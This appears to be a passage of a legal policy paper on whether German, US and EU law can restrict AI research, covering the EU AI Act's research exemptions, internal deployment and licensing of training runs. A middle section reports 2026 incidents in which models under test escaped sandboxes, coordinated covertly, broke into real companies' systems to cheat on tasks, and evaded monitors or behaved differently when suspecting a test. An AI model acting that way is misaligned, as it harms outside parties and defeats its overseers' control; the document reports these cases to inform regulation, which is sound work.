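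The government's burden would also depend on whether the law targets the content of speech. A rule requiring every developer to protect weights against theft would not target content, so the government would need only an important interest and a rule closely related to it. The result of a test of whether a model gives instructions for biological weapons depends on the content of the model's answers. If a court treated such a test as a restriction on speech, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

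Mark and Scher think that a test for biological weapons could meet even this standard. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two foreign terrorist groups. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States, so future risks can justify restricting speech.

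*Holder* supports less than this, however. The law in that case covered only help that people knowingly gave to designated groups or in coordination with them, and the Court stressed that the law did not restrict independent speech. A developer who releases weights to everyone is not cooperating with terrorists, even if some terrorists download them.

Preferring licenses also has a historical problem. England once required printers to obtain a license before publishing, and opposition to that system shaped the American idea of press freedom. A license is easier to defend than secrecy only because it would apply to a working model instead of a paper. If Congress required a license to publish articles about AI, the requirement would probably be unconstitutional even with clear criteria and quick decisions.

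Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing law either way. This is sensible because clear criteria and quick decisions would be a small burden on the government, and a court could otherwise strike down the whole system. Congress would have to pass such a law, because Mark and Scher found no existing agency with clear authority to license model releases or classify private AI research.

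### A training method, a set of weights and a safety finding

Suppose a university group discovers a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computing power. Kembery (2024) explains in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that this could be dangerous because more efficient methods let more people build capable models and weaken laws that apply only above a certain amount of computation. If runs above 10^26 operations require a license, a model that used to need slightly more than that would now need about 10^25, and its developer would no longer need a license.

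A publication ban would still be hard to justify in Germany. The method could serve many purposes, including safety research at universities that cannot afford large training runs. Parliament could instead lower the threshold to 10^25, which would restrict more training runs but leave researchers free to publish. The lawyers who accept early publication bans might allow a delay of some months while parliament did this. Their opponents would ask for evidence that someone was likely to use the method to cause harm.

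In the United States, the paper would be ordinary scientific speech, and the government would almost certainly fail to stop its publication. Any harm would depend on what many other people did later, so it would not be direct or immediate. A ban on looking for such methods, which might be one effect of the US bills against superintelligence, would be a knowledge ban in German terms.

Now suppose the group wants to release the weights of a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. By answering questions at every step, the model can supply some of the practical laboratory skills the amateur lacks. This largely defeats one of the best arguments against restricting virology papers, which is that readers don't have those skills. Even the lawyers who reject most publication bans make an exception for findings that people can use directly outside a high-security laboratory.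 These weights could well fall under that exception, so the state would have good reason to stop their release.

The state should still consider milder measures. The group could publish its paper and let approved researchers study the model on a secure computer, without giving anyone a copy. This would preserve most of the scientific exchange and prevent most of the danger. The German ban on censorship might not apply, since it protects the communication of ideas, while the authority would be checking a working tool. In the United States, a release license with Mark and Scher's safeguards would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, especially if the authority had tested the model and could show what it can do.

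The third case is a safety finding in which researchers discover a sequence of words that switches off the safeguards of several companies' models. The companies need to know about it to repair their models, and users need to know that the safeguards are unreliable. But anyone who reads the exact words can use them the same day.

The harm is more direct than with the training method, and it may be temporary. Computer security researchers often tell the manufacturer about such discoveries first and publish the details after an agreed period, for example 90 days. A German law that required the same for AI would restrict researchers only slightly, especially if they could describe the general problem at once. It should not let an official or a company extend the delay at will, because companies could then suppress embarrassing findings.

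Imposing the same delay by law would be riskier in the United States, because even a short ban on publication is a prior restraint. The government could more safely ask researchers to wait, or require companies to accept and act on reports. Waiting helps much less if the weakness is in a model whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. The state would then have to choose between keeping the finding secret indefinitely and letting everyone learn about a weakness that will remain in those copies.

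## How the EU AI Act separates research from products

The EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, imposes hardly any duties on research itself. It regulates AI mainly once someone offers it to others or starts using it. Lawmakers avoided most conflicts with freedom of research under Article 13 of the Charter this way, and kept the Act fairly close to its legal basis, the EU's power to regulate the internal market. But it is often unclear where research ends, especially for universities that publish their models and for companies that keep their best models to themselves.

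The Act bans a few practices, such as certain ways of scoring people by their social behaviour. It sets strict rules for high-risk systems, such as software that grades exams or selects job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. A general AI system combines one of these models with whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window.

The EU AI Act's rules for a system apply when its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes the provider's own first use of it in the EU. For general-purpose models, *Article 2* of the Act mentions only placing on the market.

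### Two exemptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

Schöbel (2025), in *Der AI Act und die Wissenschaftsfreiheit*, describes Article 2(6) as covering research with AI and Article 2(8) as covering research on AI. If astronomers build a model to find planets in telescope data, Article 2(8) covers their work while they train and test it. Using the model counts as putting it into service, so from then on they need Article 2(6), which protects them as long as the model serves only science. A company that develops software for selecting job applicants can also rely on Article 2(8) during development,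 but it must comply with the Act when it starts selling the software.

The reasons for both exemptions are in *Recital 25*, one of the non-binding paragraphs that introduce the EU AI Act. The lawmakers wanted to support innovation, respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. They expressly included product-oriented research in Article 2(8), the exemption for work before release. This makes it unnecessary to separate applied research from product development, a distinction that is difficult to draw under the Basic Law.

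Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model only if science is its "sole purpose," so research must be kept separate from other uses. Schöbel concludes that a system used for both research and teaching is not exempt. If linguists build a model for their own studies and the university then uses it to grade exams, the model loses the exemption and becomes part of a high-risk system. Under Recital 25, other AI systems do not become exempt just because scientists use them, so a commercial chatbot used by a biologist remains subject to the Act.

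Both exemptions leave other laws, such as data protection law, in place. Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If a hospital tests software that ranks emergency patients, the exemption covers tests on old records but not on people waiting for treatment. To test a high-risk system in real-world conditions, the developer needs a testing plan or has to work in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment that an authority supervises.

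The EU AI Act tightens its rules when testing moves into real-world conditions, much as German genetic engineering law distinguishes between greenhouses and open fields. This is a sensible place to draw the line for most software, because outsiders face little risk before then. It works less well for frontier models, which can endanger outsiders during training even if nobody tests them in real-world conditions as the Act defines them.

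### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems but did not change Article 2(6) or 2(8).

The main change for developers concerns testing. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows real-world tests outside sandboxes for more high-risk systems, including those in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to set up an EU-wide sandbox with priority access for smaller companies. These changes help companies close to selling a product more than they help scientists.

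The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. This ban also separates research from products. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers may still work on the technical ability to generate images. The ban applies to them only when they place a prohibited system on the market or put it into service.

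### Universities that publish their models

The best-founded criticism from academics is that the research exemptions do not mention publication. AI researchers often upload code and model weights to sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face with their papers, and major conferences encourage this. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service but not placing it on the market. Article 2(8) stops applying once the model is on the market. An upload could therefore end both protections and expose a university group to duties written for companies like Google.

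An upload counts as placing on the market only if the researchers act "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include supplying something for free. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, whether an activity is commercial depends on circumstances such as how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count. Wernick and Meding think "commercial activity" is broad enough to cover scientists acting in a professional capacity.

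A narrower reading seems better. A professor who uploads a model so that others can check a paper is not doing business in any ordinary sense, and courts have to interpret the Act in line with freedom of research under the Charter. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models do not settle the question. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, they list public repositories among the places where a developer can place a model on the market. But the list gives examples of how developers make models available commercially, so it does not imply that every upload is commercial.

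In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) argue more broadly that the exemptions rely on an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research, although universities and companies often develop AI together. They fear that researchers will choose projects for their legal safety instead of their scientific value. Their criticism of the distinction does not quite fit the text, because Article 2(8) protects companies and universities alike. Their concern about joint projects is justified for Article 2(6), however, because every partner can lose the exemption if one of them plans to sell the result.

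Suppose a university trains a language model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 7 × 10^23 in total. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that generates language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). The university's model exceeds that threshold, although many smaller academic models do not.

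Article 2(8) exempts the group's training and testing, and Article 2(6) exempts its own scientific use of the finished model. If the group then uploads the weights non-commercially under an open-source licence, it still has no duties under the Act. If a court considered the upload commercial, the group would become the provider of a general-purpose model, but the Act excuses providers of open-source models from most of the documentation unless the models pose systemic risk. The group would mainly need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, which a university that can organise such a large training run can probably manage.

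The group could also cite Recital 109, which says that people who develop or use models for scientific research need not comply with the duties for general-purpose models. But *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that a recital cannot override the Act's articles, so relying on Recital 109 alone is risky.

Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish only models, not complete systems, and to allow their use only for research. They concede that this advice does not work well for general-purpose models. It can even add to researchers' obligations, because a research-only licence is not an open-source licence, so they would lose the relief from documentation requirements. Researchers also have reason to be cautious about adding a public chatbot to their website, since they would then be offering a system as well as a model.

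Wernick and Meding also warn that even internal research on banned systems could lead to liability, because the bans cover use as well as sale. This seems wrong where research meets the conditions of Article 2(6), which exempts it from the whole Act, including the bans. But breaking a ban can bring a fine of up to 35 million euros, so researchers may not want to test this in court. Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation that confirms the freedom to publish. The Omnibus left the exemptions unchanged, so researchers still have to rely on the general wording.

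An exemption for every academic publication would go too far, because it would cover the weights of a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A better rule would protect publication below a certain level of capability and require safeguards above it.

### Duties that begin during training

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can contest the classification. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaches this threshold in about 29 days.

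A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computers well in advance, so they usually know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects them to estimate the computation before the main training run starts.

Providers of these models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. The guidelines require providers to assess and reduce risks continuously throughout a model's life, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Under the guidelines, that life begins when the main training run starts, long before release.

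The code of practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Pistillo quotes the commitment signatories make to assess risks during development and to continue only if they find the risks acceptable. This is the closest the EU framework comes to restricting a training run. But each company makes the assessment itself, and companies that do not sign the code can try to show compliance in another way.

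These duties are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which exempts development before release from the Act. The most plausible explanation is that they are steps a company must take to prepare for a release. A car maker has to test the brakes of a new model before selling it, but violates no product rule by scrapping an untested prototype. Similarly, a company that trains a large model and then deletes it has probably not violated the Act, even if it never assessed the risks.

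The notification duty fits this explanation less well, because a company may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Only a "provider" has to notify, and the Act defines a provider of a model as someone who places it on the market. A company could therefore argue that it is not yet a provider during training. The Commission could reply that, on this reading, the duty to report models that "will" meet the threshold would achieve very little. That reply is convincing if the company plans to release the model in the EU, but much weaker if it does not.

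The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. None of these rules requires a permit for a training run.

### Models used only inside the company

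AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Employees can use it to write code or to help develop its successor. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers this internal use, but argues that it usually does.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal use starts from the rule that putting a system into service includes the provider's own use in the EU. A company that gives its staff in Munich an internal coding assistant has therefore put a system into service. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Since a model needs some software around it to be useful, the recital would cover almost all internal use.

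The opposing argument is that Article 2 mentions putting systems into service, but not putting models into service. The Act's definition of general-purpose models also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. And calling a model "on the market" is odd when nobody outside the company can get it. Recital 97 itself excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

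Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Using an unreleased model to check customers' messages for abuse would probably count. It is less clear whether using a model only to suggest experiments to the company's researchers would.

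Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". This sentence comes right after the exception for internal processes, so it may mean that the exception does not apply to these models. But it may also mean only that the obligations always apply once these models are on the market. The first reading fits the recital better, but a court may hesitate to base a major duty on a recital when the articles do not clearly contain it.

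Covering only the system would achieve little, because an internal coding assistant is normally not a high-risk system and so has few duties attached to it. The duties to test for dangerous abilities and protect the weights come from the rules on models, where the legal basis for covering internal use is weakest.

A company might also argue that its internal model is exempt under Article 2(6) because it serves only science. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because a general model is rarely "specifically" developed for science and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats work such as scaling up production as product research.

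By analogy, if researchers trained a small model to deceive them so that they could study deception, the model would serve scientific research. A project to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. The purpose of the work is a better guide than its size. As Pistillo acknowledges, CERN's particle collider is enormous and still purely scientific. EU data protection law has a broad concept of scientific research that includes applied and privately funded work. But even a broad definition would not help a company that uses its model partly to improve its products, because science would not be the model's sole purpose.

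Critics who want stricter rules worry that the most dangerous stage of AI development may go unregulated. Researchers fear that AI systems that help build their successors could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. Pistillo points out that if the Act excluded general-purpose models used internally, it could apply to a company's less capable systems but not to its most capable ones. The exclusion would also create poor incentives, since a company could keep using a model it considered too dangerous to sell, with fewer duties than if it sold it.

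This is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker one for reading the current law broadly. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes research, development and prototyping before release as outside the Act. Lawmakers therefore accepted that some risky work would fall outside the Act, though they may not have expected companies to use unreleased models so heavily.

Suppose a company in Paris trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, uses it internally for a year and then releases it across the EU. The company doesn't need permission to train, but it must notify the Commission around the start of training, because it already knows that the model will exceed the threshold and plans to release it. If it has signed the code of practice, it must also assess the risks as training proceeds.

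A company puts a system into service when its employees start using the model. If the model helps run a chatbot that the company already sells, the Commission would probably apply the duties for models from that day. If the model only helps design the next one, the company can reasonably argue that those duties begin a year later, at release. If the company cancels the release, most of them may never apply. The lack of a clear rule is a serious weakness because the model could be stolen at any time during that year.

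### A model trained outside the EU

Suppose a Californian company trains a model in Texas and never offers it in the EU. The Act's duties for models do not apply, however large the training run, because the company has not placed the model on the EU market. If it sold access to customers in Germany, it would have to comply, even though it trained the model in Texas.

Parts of the Act could still apply if people in the EU, including the company's own employees in a European office, used a system built on the model. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an internal research system abroad and passes the results to its European staff. But Recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the EU, so a German newspaper could probably quote the model without making its developer subject to the Act.

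If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the original developer remains responsible for the model under the Commission's guidelines, according to PPC Land, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. In that case, the company that brings the product to Europe takes over the duties, though it may find it hard to document a training run it did not carry out.

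If none of this happens, the Act does not apply, even if the model could endanger people in Europe, for example if someone stole its weights. A stricter product rule would not change this, because a company that does not want to sell in the EU has little reason to fear losing access to the EU market.

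## Evidence of danger from AI systems before release

A state that restricts AI research, and not just AI products, needs evidence that harm can occur before a model is released to the public. Most of that evidence came from simulations until July and August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had attacked real computer systems during testing.

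The timing of a possible harm determines which rules could prevent it. A rule that applies on release comes too late if a model does damage during training or while only its developer is using it, and it doesn't stop thieves from copying the weights. But if the harm would come from customers who misuse the model, the state can usually let researchers train and study it, then impose conditions on its release.

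### Attacks by models in training and testing

The most serious known case began while OpenAI was still training the model responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company trained several research models in May and June 2026 that it did not plan to release. It used sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the models' actions from reaching the outside world. But copies of one model working on separate tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and on 26 May one of the copies reached the internet.

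An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the managers who dealt with a resulting outage in July did not realise what had caused it. After repairs, OpenAI resumed testing the models' hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for ways to cheat on the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, ten days after the first attack on an outside company.

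Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently. They found that about 1,200 AI agents (here, copies of a model that each work on a task alone) were involved within a single week (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI's explanation is that training had reinforced some forms of cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Great persistence and weak barriers were therefore enough to cause the damage without any hostile goal.

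After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case that the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

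In all four cases, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, put malicious software in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

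Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that view after further experiments. When its researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI had a similar problem in a test where it had deliberately given agents internet access. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026).

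In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, the security specialist McKerchar attributes the incidents more to failed containment than to a new kind of attacker. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. This supports a constitutional argument that requiring isolation for such tests would be less restrictive than a ban and nearly as effective. The argument applies well to Anthropic's case, where the connection was open, but less well to OpenAI's, where agents broke through barriers the company had deliberately set up.

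### Whether developers would notice

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. In one test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often models used login details or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the earlier Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

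The fall from 39% to about 3% suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away. But the lower figure is less reassuring if models behave better when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states and concluded that in 43% of audit transcripts, treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. For three earlier models, the share was 32% to 36%. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

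UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports the same problem in external testing. In AISI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. This does not contradict Anthropic's 43%, because considering the possibility of a test is much more common than acting on it.

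The AISI report mainly concerns monitors, usually other AI models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning and can stop it. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 summarises the experiments in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). In one, researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use if the model can do the hard part without writing it down.

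Researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

Anthropic's 3.1% measures how often the model leaves its boundaries without being told to, while AISI's 45% measures how often it succeeds unnoticed when told to try. Mythos 5.2 may therefore be both better behaved than Mythos 5 and harder to catch. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

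Data from ordinary internal use looks less alarming. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, always to finish a user's task. For a company monitoring a million responses a day, that is still up to 100 daily cases. In separate tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 sabotaged safety research on its own initiative, though AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

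### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers also use unreleased models to build the next ones. Faster progress is not harmful in itself, but it leaves less time for safety work. If a company needs three months to test each model, testing takes up a quarter of the time between models when they arrive every twelve months, and half when they arrive every six.

METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of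 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the results apply to more complex real-world work. A company can also move twice as fast while people still supply the important ideas. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this.

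METR and Anthropic disagree about how close earlier models came to Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) objects more strongly to Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research.

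METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. That outlook covers one company over a short period, and a court cannot tell from it how likely AI research is to outrun human control.

### Stolen weights and released models

There is less evidence about theft, and no theft of an unreleased frontier model's weights appears to be on public record. The best-known leak happened in 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

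The Hugging Face incident shows that a leading company's internal network can be vulnerable. OpenAI responded partly by tightening access to its model weights. Attackers are also getting better tools. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling about every eight months. AISI later shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models in the analysis exceeded that trend.

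Tests of how a model could be misused after release are also relevant to the danger before release, because what a thief could do with a stolen model depends on its abilities. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 uses separate filters to block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.2, for approved organisations, is more permissive. A thief who had the weights could run the model without those filters.

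In a biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's documentation, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons. The evidence is stronger for hacking. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, according to Pogorelec. Requiring a licence to release the model could address both risks without restricting the research, as long as no one steals the model.

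### What nobody knows

Researchers do not agree on the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave lower figures. That is a striking level of concern, but all of them were estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

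The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an assessment by about 100 experts backed by more than 30 governments, also found wide disagreement about whether people might lose control of AI. It concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The report predates the summer's incidents, which make its finding of improvement more important.

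There is also no known case of an unreleased model causing large-scale harm. Companies lost data, money and time in the incidents of 2026, but nobody is known to have died or been injured. This record is somewhat reassuring, though it covers only a few years and much weaker models than developers now expect to build.

### Facts, conjecture and the disputes between them

Two companies and a government institute have reported, against their own interest, that models under test broke into strangers' computers, so this is hard to dispute. The harm to property and private data would support duties to isolate and monitor such tests, even if courts required more than precaution as a justification. If a laboratory repeated OpenAI's test with the same gaps, German police could probably treat the test as a concrete danger.

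AISI's results on monitoring and METR's estimate of faster research are also factual indications of risk, though they come from artificial tasks or partly secret data. German law lets parliament act on unproven risks, so parliament could rely on this evidence for precautionary rules. It is still conjecture that an unreleased model will kill large numbers of people, or that AI research will speed up until people lose control of it.

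Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this conjecture is coherent enough to trigger the strict standard from the particle collider case. Those who think it is can point out that researchers have observed AI systems take several of the necessary steps, including escaping a sandbox, acting undetected and stealing login details. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists the possibilities that the company's models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that their abilities change suddenly with scale.

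Opponents can reply that different models took these steps under different conditions, usually without the normal safeguards, and that nobody has shown how the steps would lead to mass death. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that a model had goals beyond its task or tried to evade oversight. The first view seems better on the narrow question of coherence, because experts can examine and test each step, which they could not do with the collider complainant's "atto-quasar". But that view establishes only that the state must take suitable precautions, which may include isolation.

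A second dispute is about which research the evidence justifies restricting. Nearly all the attacks happened in tests that told a model to hack something, so researchers could argue that the attacks justify rules for hacking tests but not for training runs in general. The strongest counterargument is that OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But that is only one company, and a court would want to know whether others have seen the same thing. For now it would have to ask the companies, which hold most of the evidence and can misread it, as Anthropic's first account of its incidents shows.

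## Reporting duties, safety conditions and licenses for AI training

No German or EU court appears to have ruled on a restriction of AI training, so predictions of how one would rule have to rest on cases about maize fields, university courses and nuclear reactors. Those cases support mild measures better than strict ones.

### Reporting large runs

A reporting duty would require developers to tell an authority before a large training run begins who is training the model, where, and with how much computation. The duty helps protect life and health, because an authority cannot react to a danger it does not know about. It interferes with research only by adding some paperwork. Voluntary reporting would be less restrictive but also less effective, since the most careless developers could choose not to report.

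A court would almost certainly uphold the reporting duty. The register of genetically modified plants is a close precedent. It placed little burden on researchers, who had to give notice three working days before releasing an experimental plant. Baer writes that the duty to reflect and inform, which the Court upheld in 1978, is not censorship. EU law would hardly limit a reporting duty more strictly, and the AI Act already contains a notification duty.

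The Federal Constitutional Court saw no trade secrets in the register, because anyone can look at a field and the plants' modified traits were already online. An AI register differs in this respect, because a training run happens indoors and competitors would like to know its size and date. Parliament should therefore keep most of an AI register closed to the public, as it did with the farmers' names and addresses.

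*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. This weakens the reporting duty in practice but does not make it unsuitable.

### Securing the weights

A duty to protect model weights against theft costs money and slows researchers down because they can no longer copy a model to their own machines. The milder alternative would be to let developers choose their own precautions and hold them liable for any damage. The Constitutional Court has accepted strict liability for researchers, but liability works badly here because no laboratory could pay for the damage from a pandemic and nobody can recall weights once they have been copied.

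A German court would probably uphold a security duty if its demands grew with the danger. In the genetic engineering case, the Court counted it in the law's favour that farmers had to take the listed precautions only as far as each case required. Guarding a small university model as heavily as a frontier model could cost more than training it, and the extra security would protect nobody if similar models were free to download. An EU court would look for some scientific basis for the risk, which tests of a model's abilities can provide.

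The duty is a much more serious restriction for a group that wants to publish its weights, because it bans that group from publishing them. The state therefore has to justify it as a publication ban.

### Outside tests during training

A stricter statute could require developers to pause at fixed points and let independent testers look for dangerous abilities. This would slow developers down and give outsiders access to unpublished methods. A milder rule would let developers run the tests themselves and report the results. But Anthropic at first misjudged its own security incidents, so parliament could reasonably consider self-testing less effective.

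The nearest precedent is about teaching. In North Rhine-Westphalia, private universities needed state recognition, which required a majority of their degree programmes to pass an outside review called accreditation. An agency refused to accredit two programmes at a private university of applied sciences, and the dispute reached the Federal Constitutional Court. The court's *Order of the First Senate of 17 February 2016* (2016) called the system "complete preventive monitoring" and a serious interference with the freedom of research and teaching, partly because of the expense. State auditors put the agencies' fees at 10,000 to 15,000 euros per programme and the universities' internal costs at 30,000 to 38,000.

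The Court struck the rules down because the state parliament had left the standards to others, not because the rules required outside review. By analogy, a court would probably call compulsory AI testing a serious interference but accept it if parliament itself laid down what testers look for, who may test and what happens after a bad result. The aim of such testing is weightier than protecting the quality of degrees, which was the aim of the rules the Court struck down. But testers could assess only what the model can do, not the merit of the research question.

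### A license before training

A license requirement forbids a training run until an authority permits it. The closest milder alternative is a notice with a waiting period, after which the developer may start unless the authority objects. EU law on laboratory work with modified microorganisms uses both. Low-risk work in a new laboratory may begin 45 days after the notice if the authority does not object, but work in the two highest risk classes needs written consent.

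A waiting period and a license requirement differ mainly when the authority is overworked or careless. If nobody has examined a dangerous project, it can go ahead once the waiting period ends, but it cannot start without a license where one is required. The waiting period is therefore not quite as effective, and a court would probably let parliament require a license for the most dangerous training runs. Licensing pure science would not be new, since EU law already requires a permit for every project with laboratory animals, including basic research. However, no court has approved a license for research whose danger is as disputed as that of AI training, and licensing has the least certain outcome of the four measures.

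### A license above 10^26 operations

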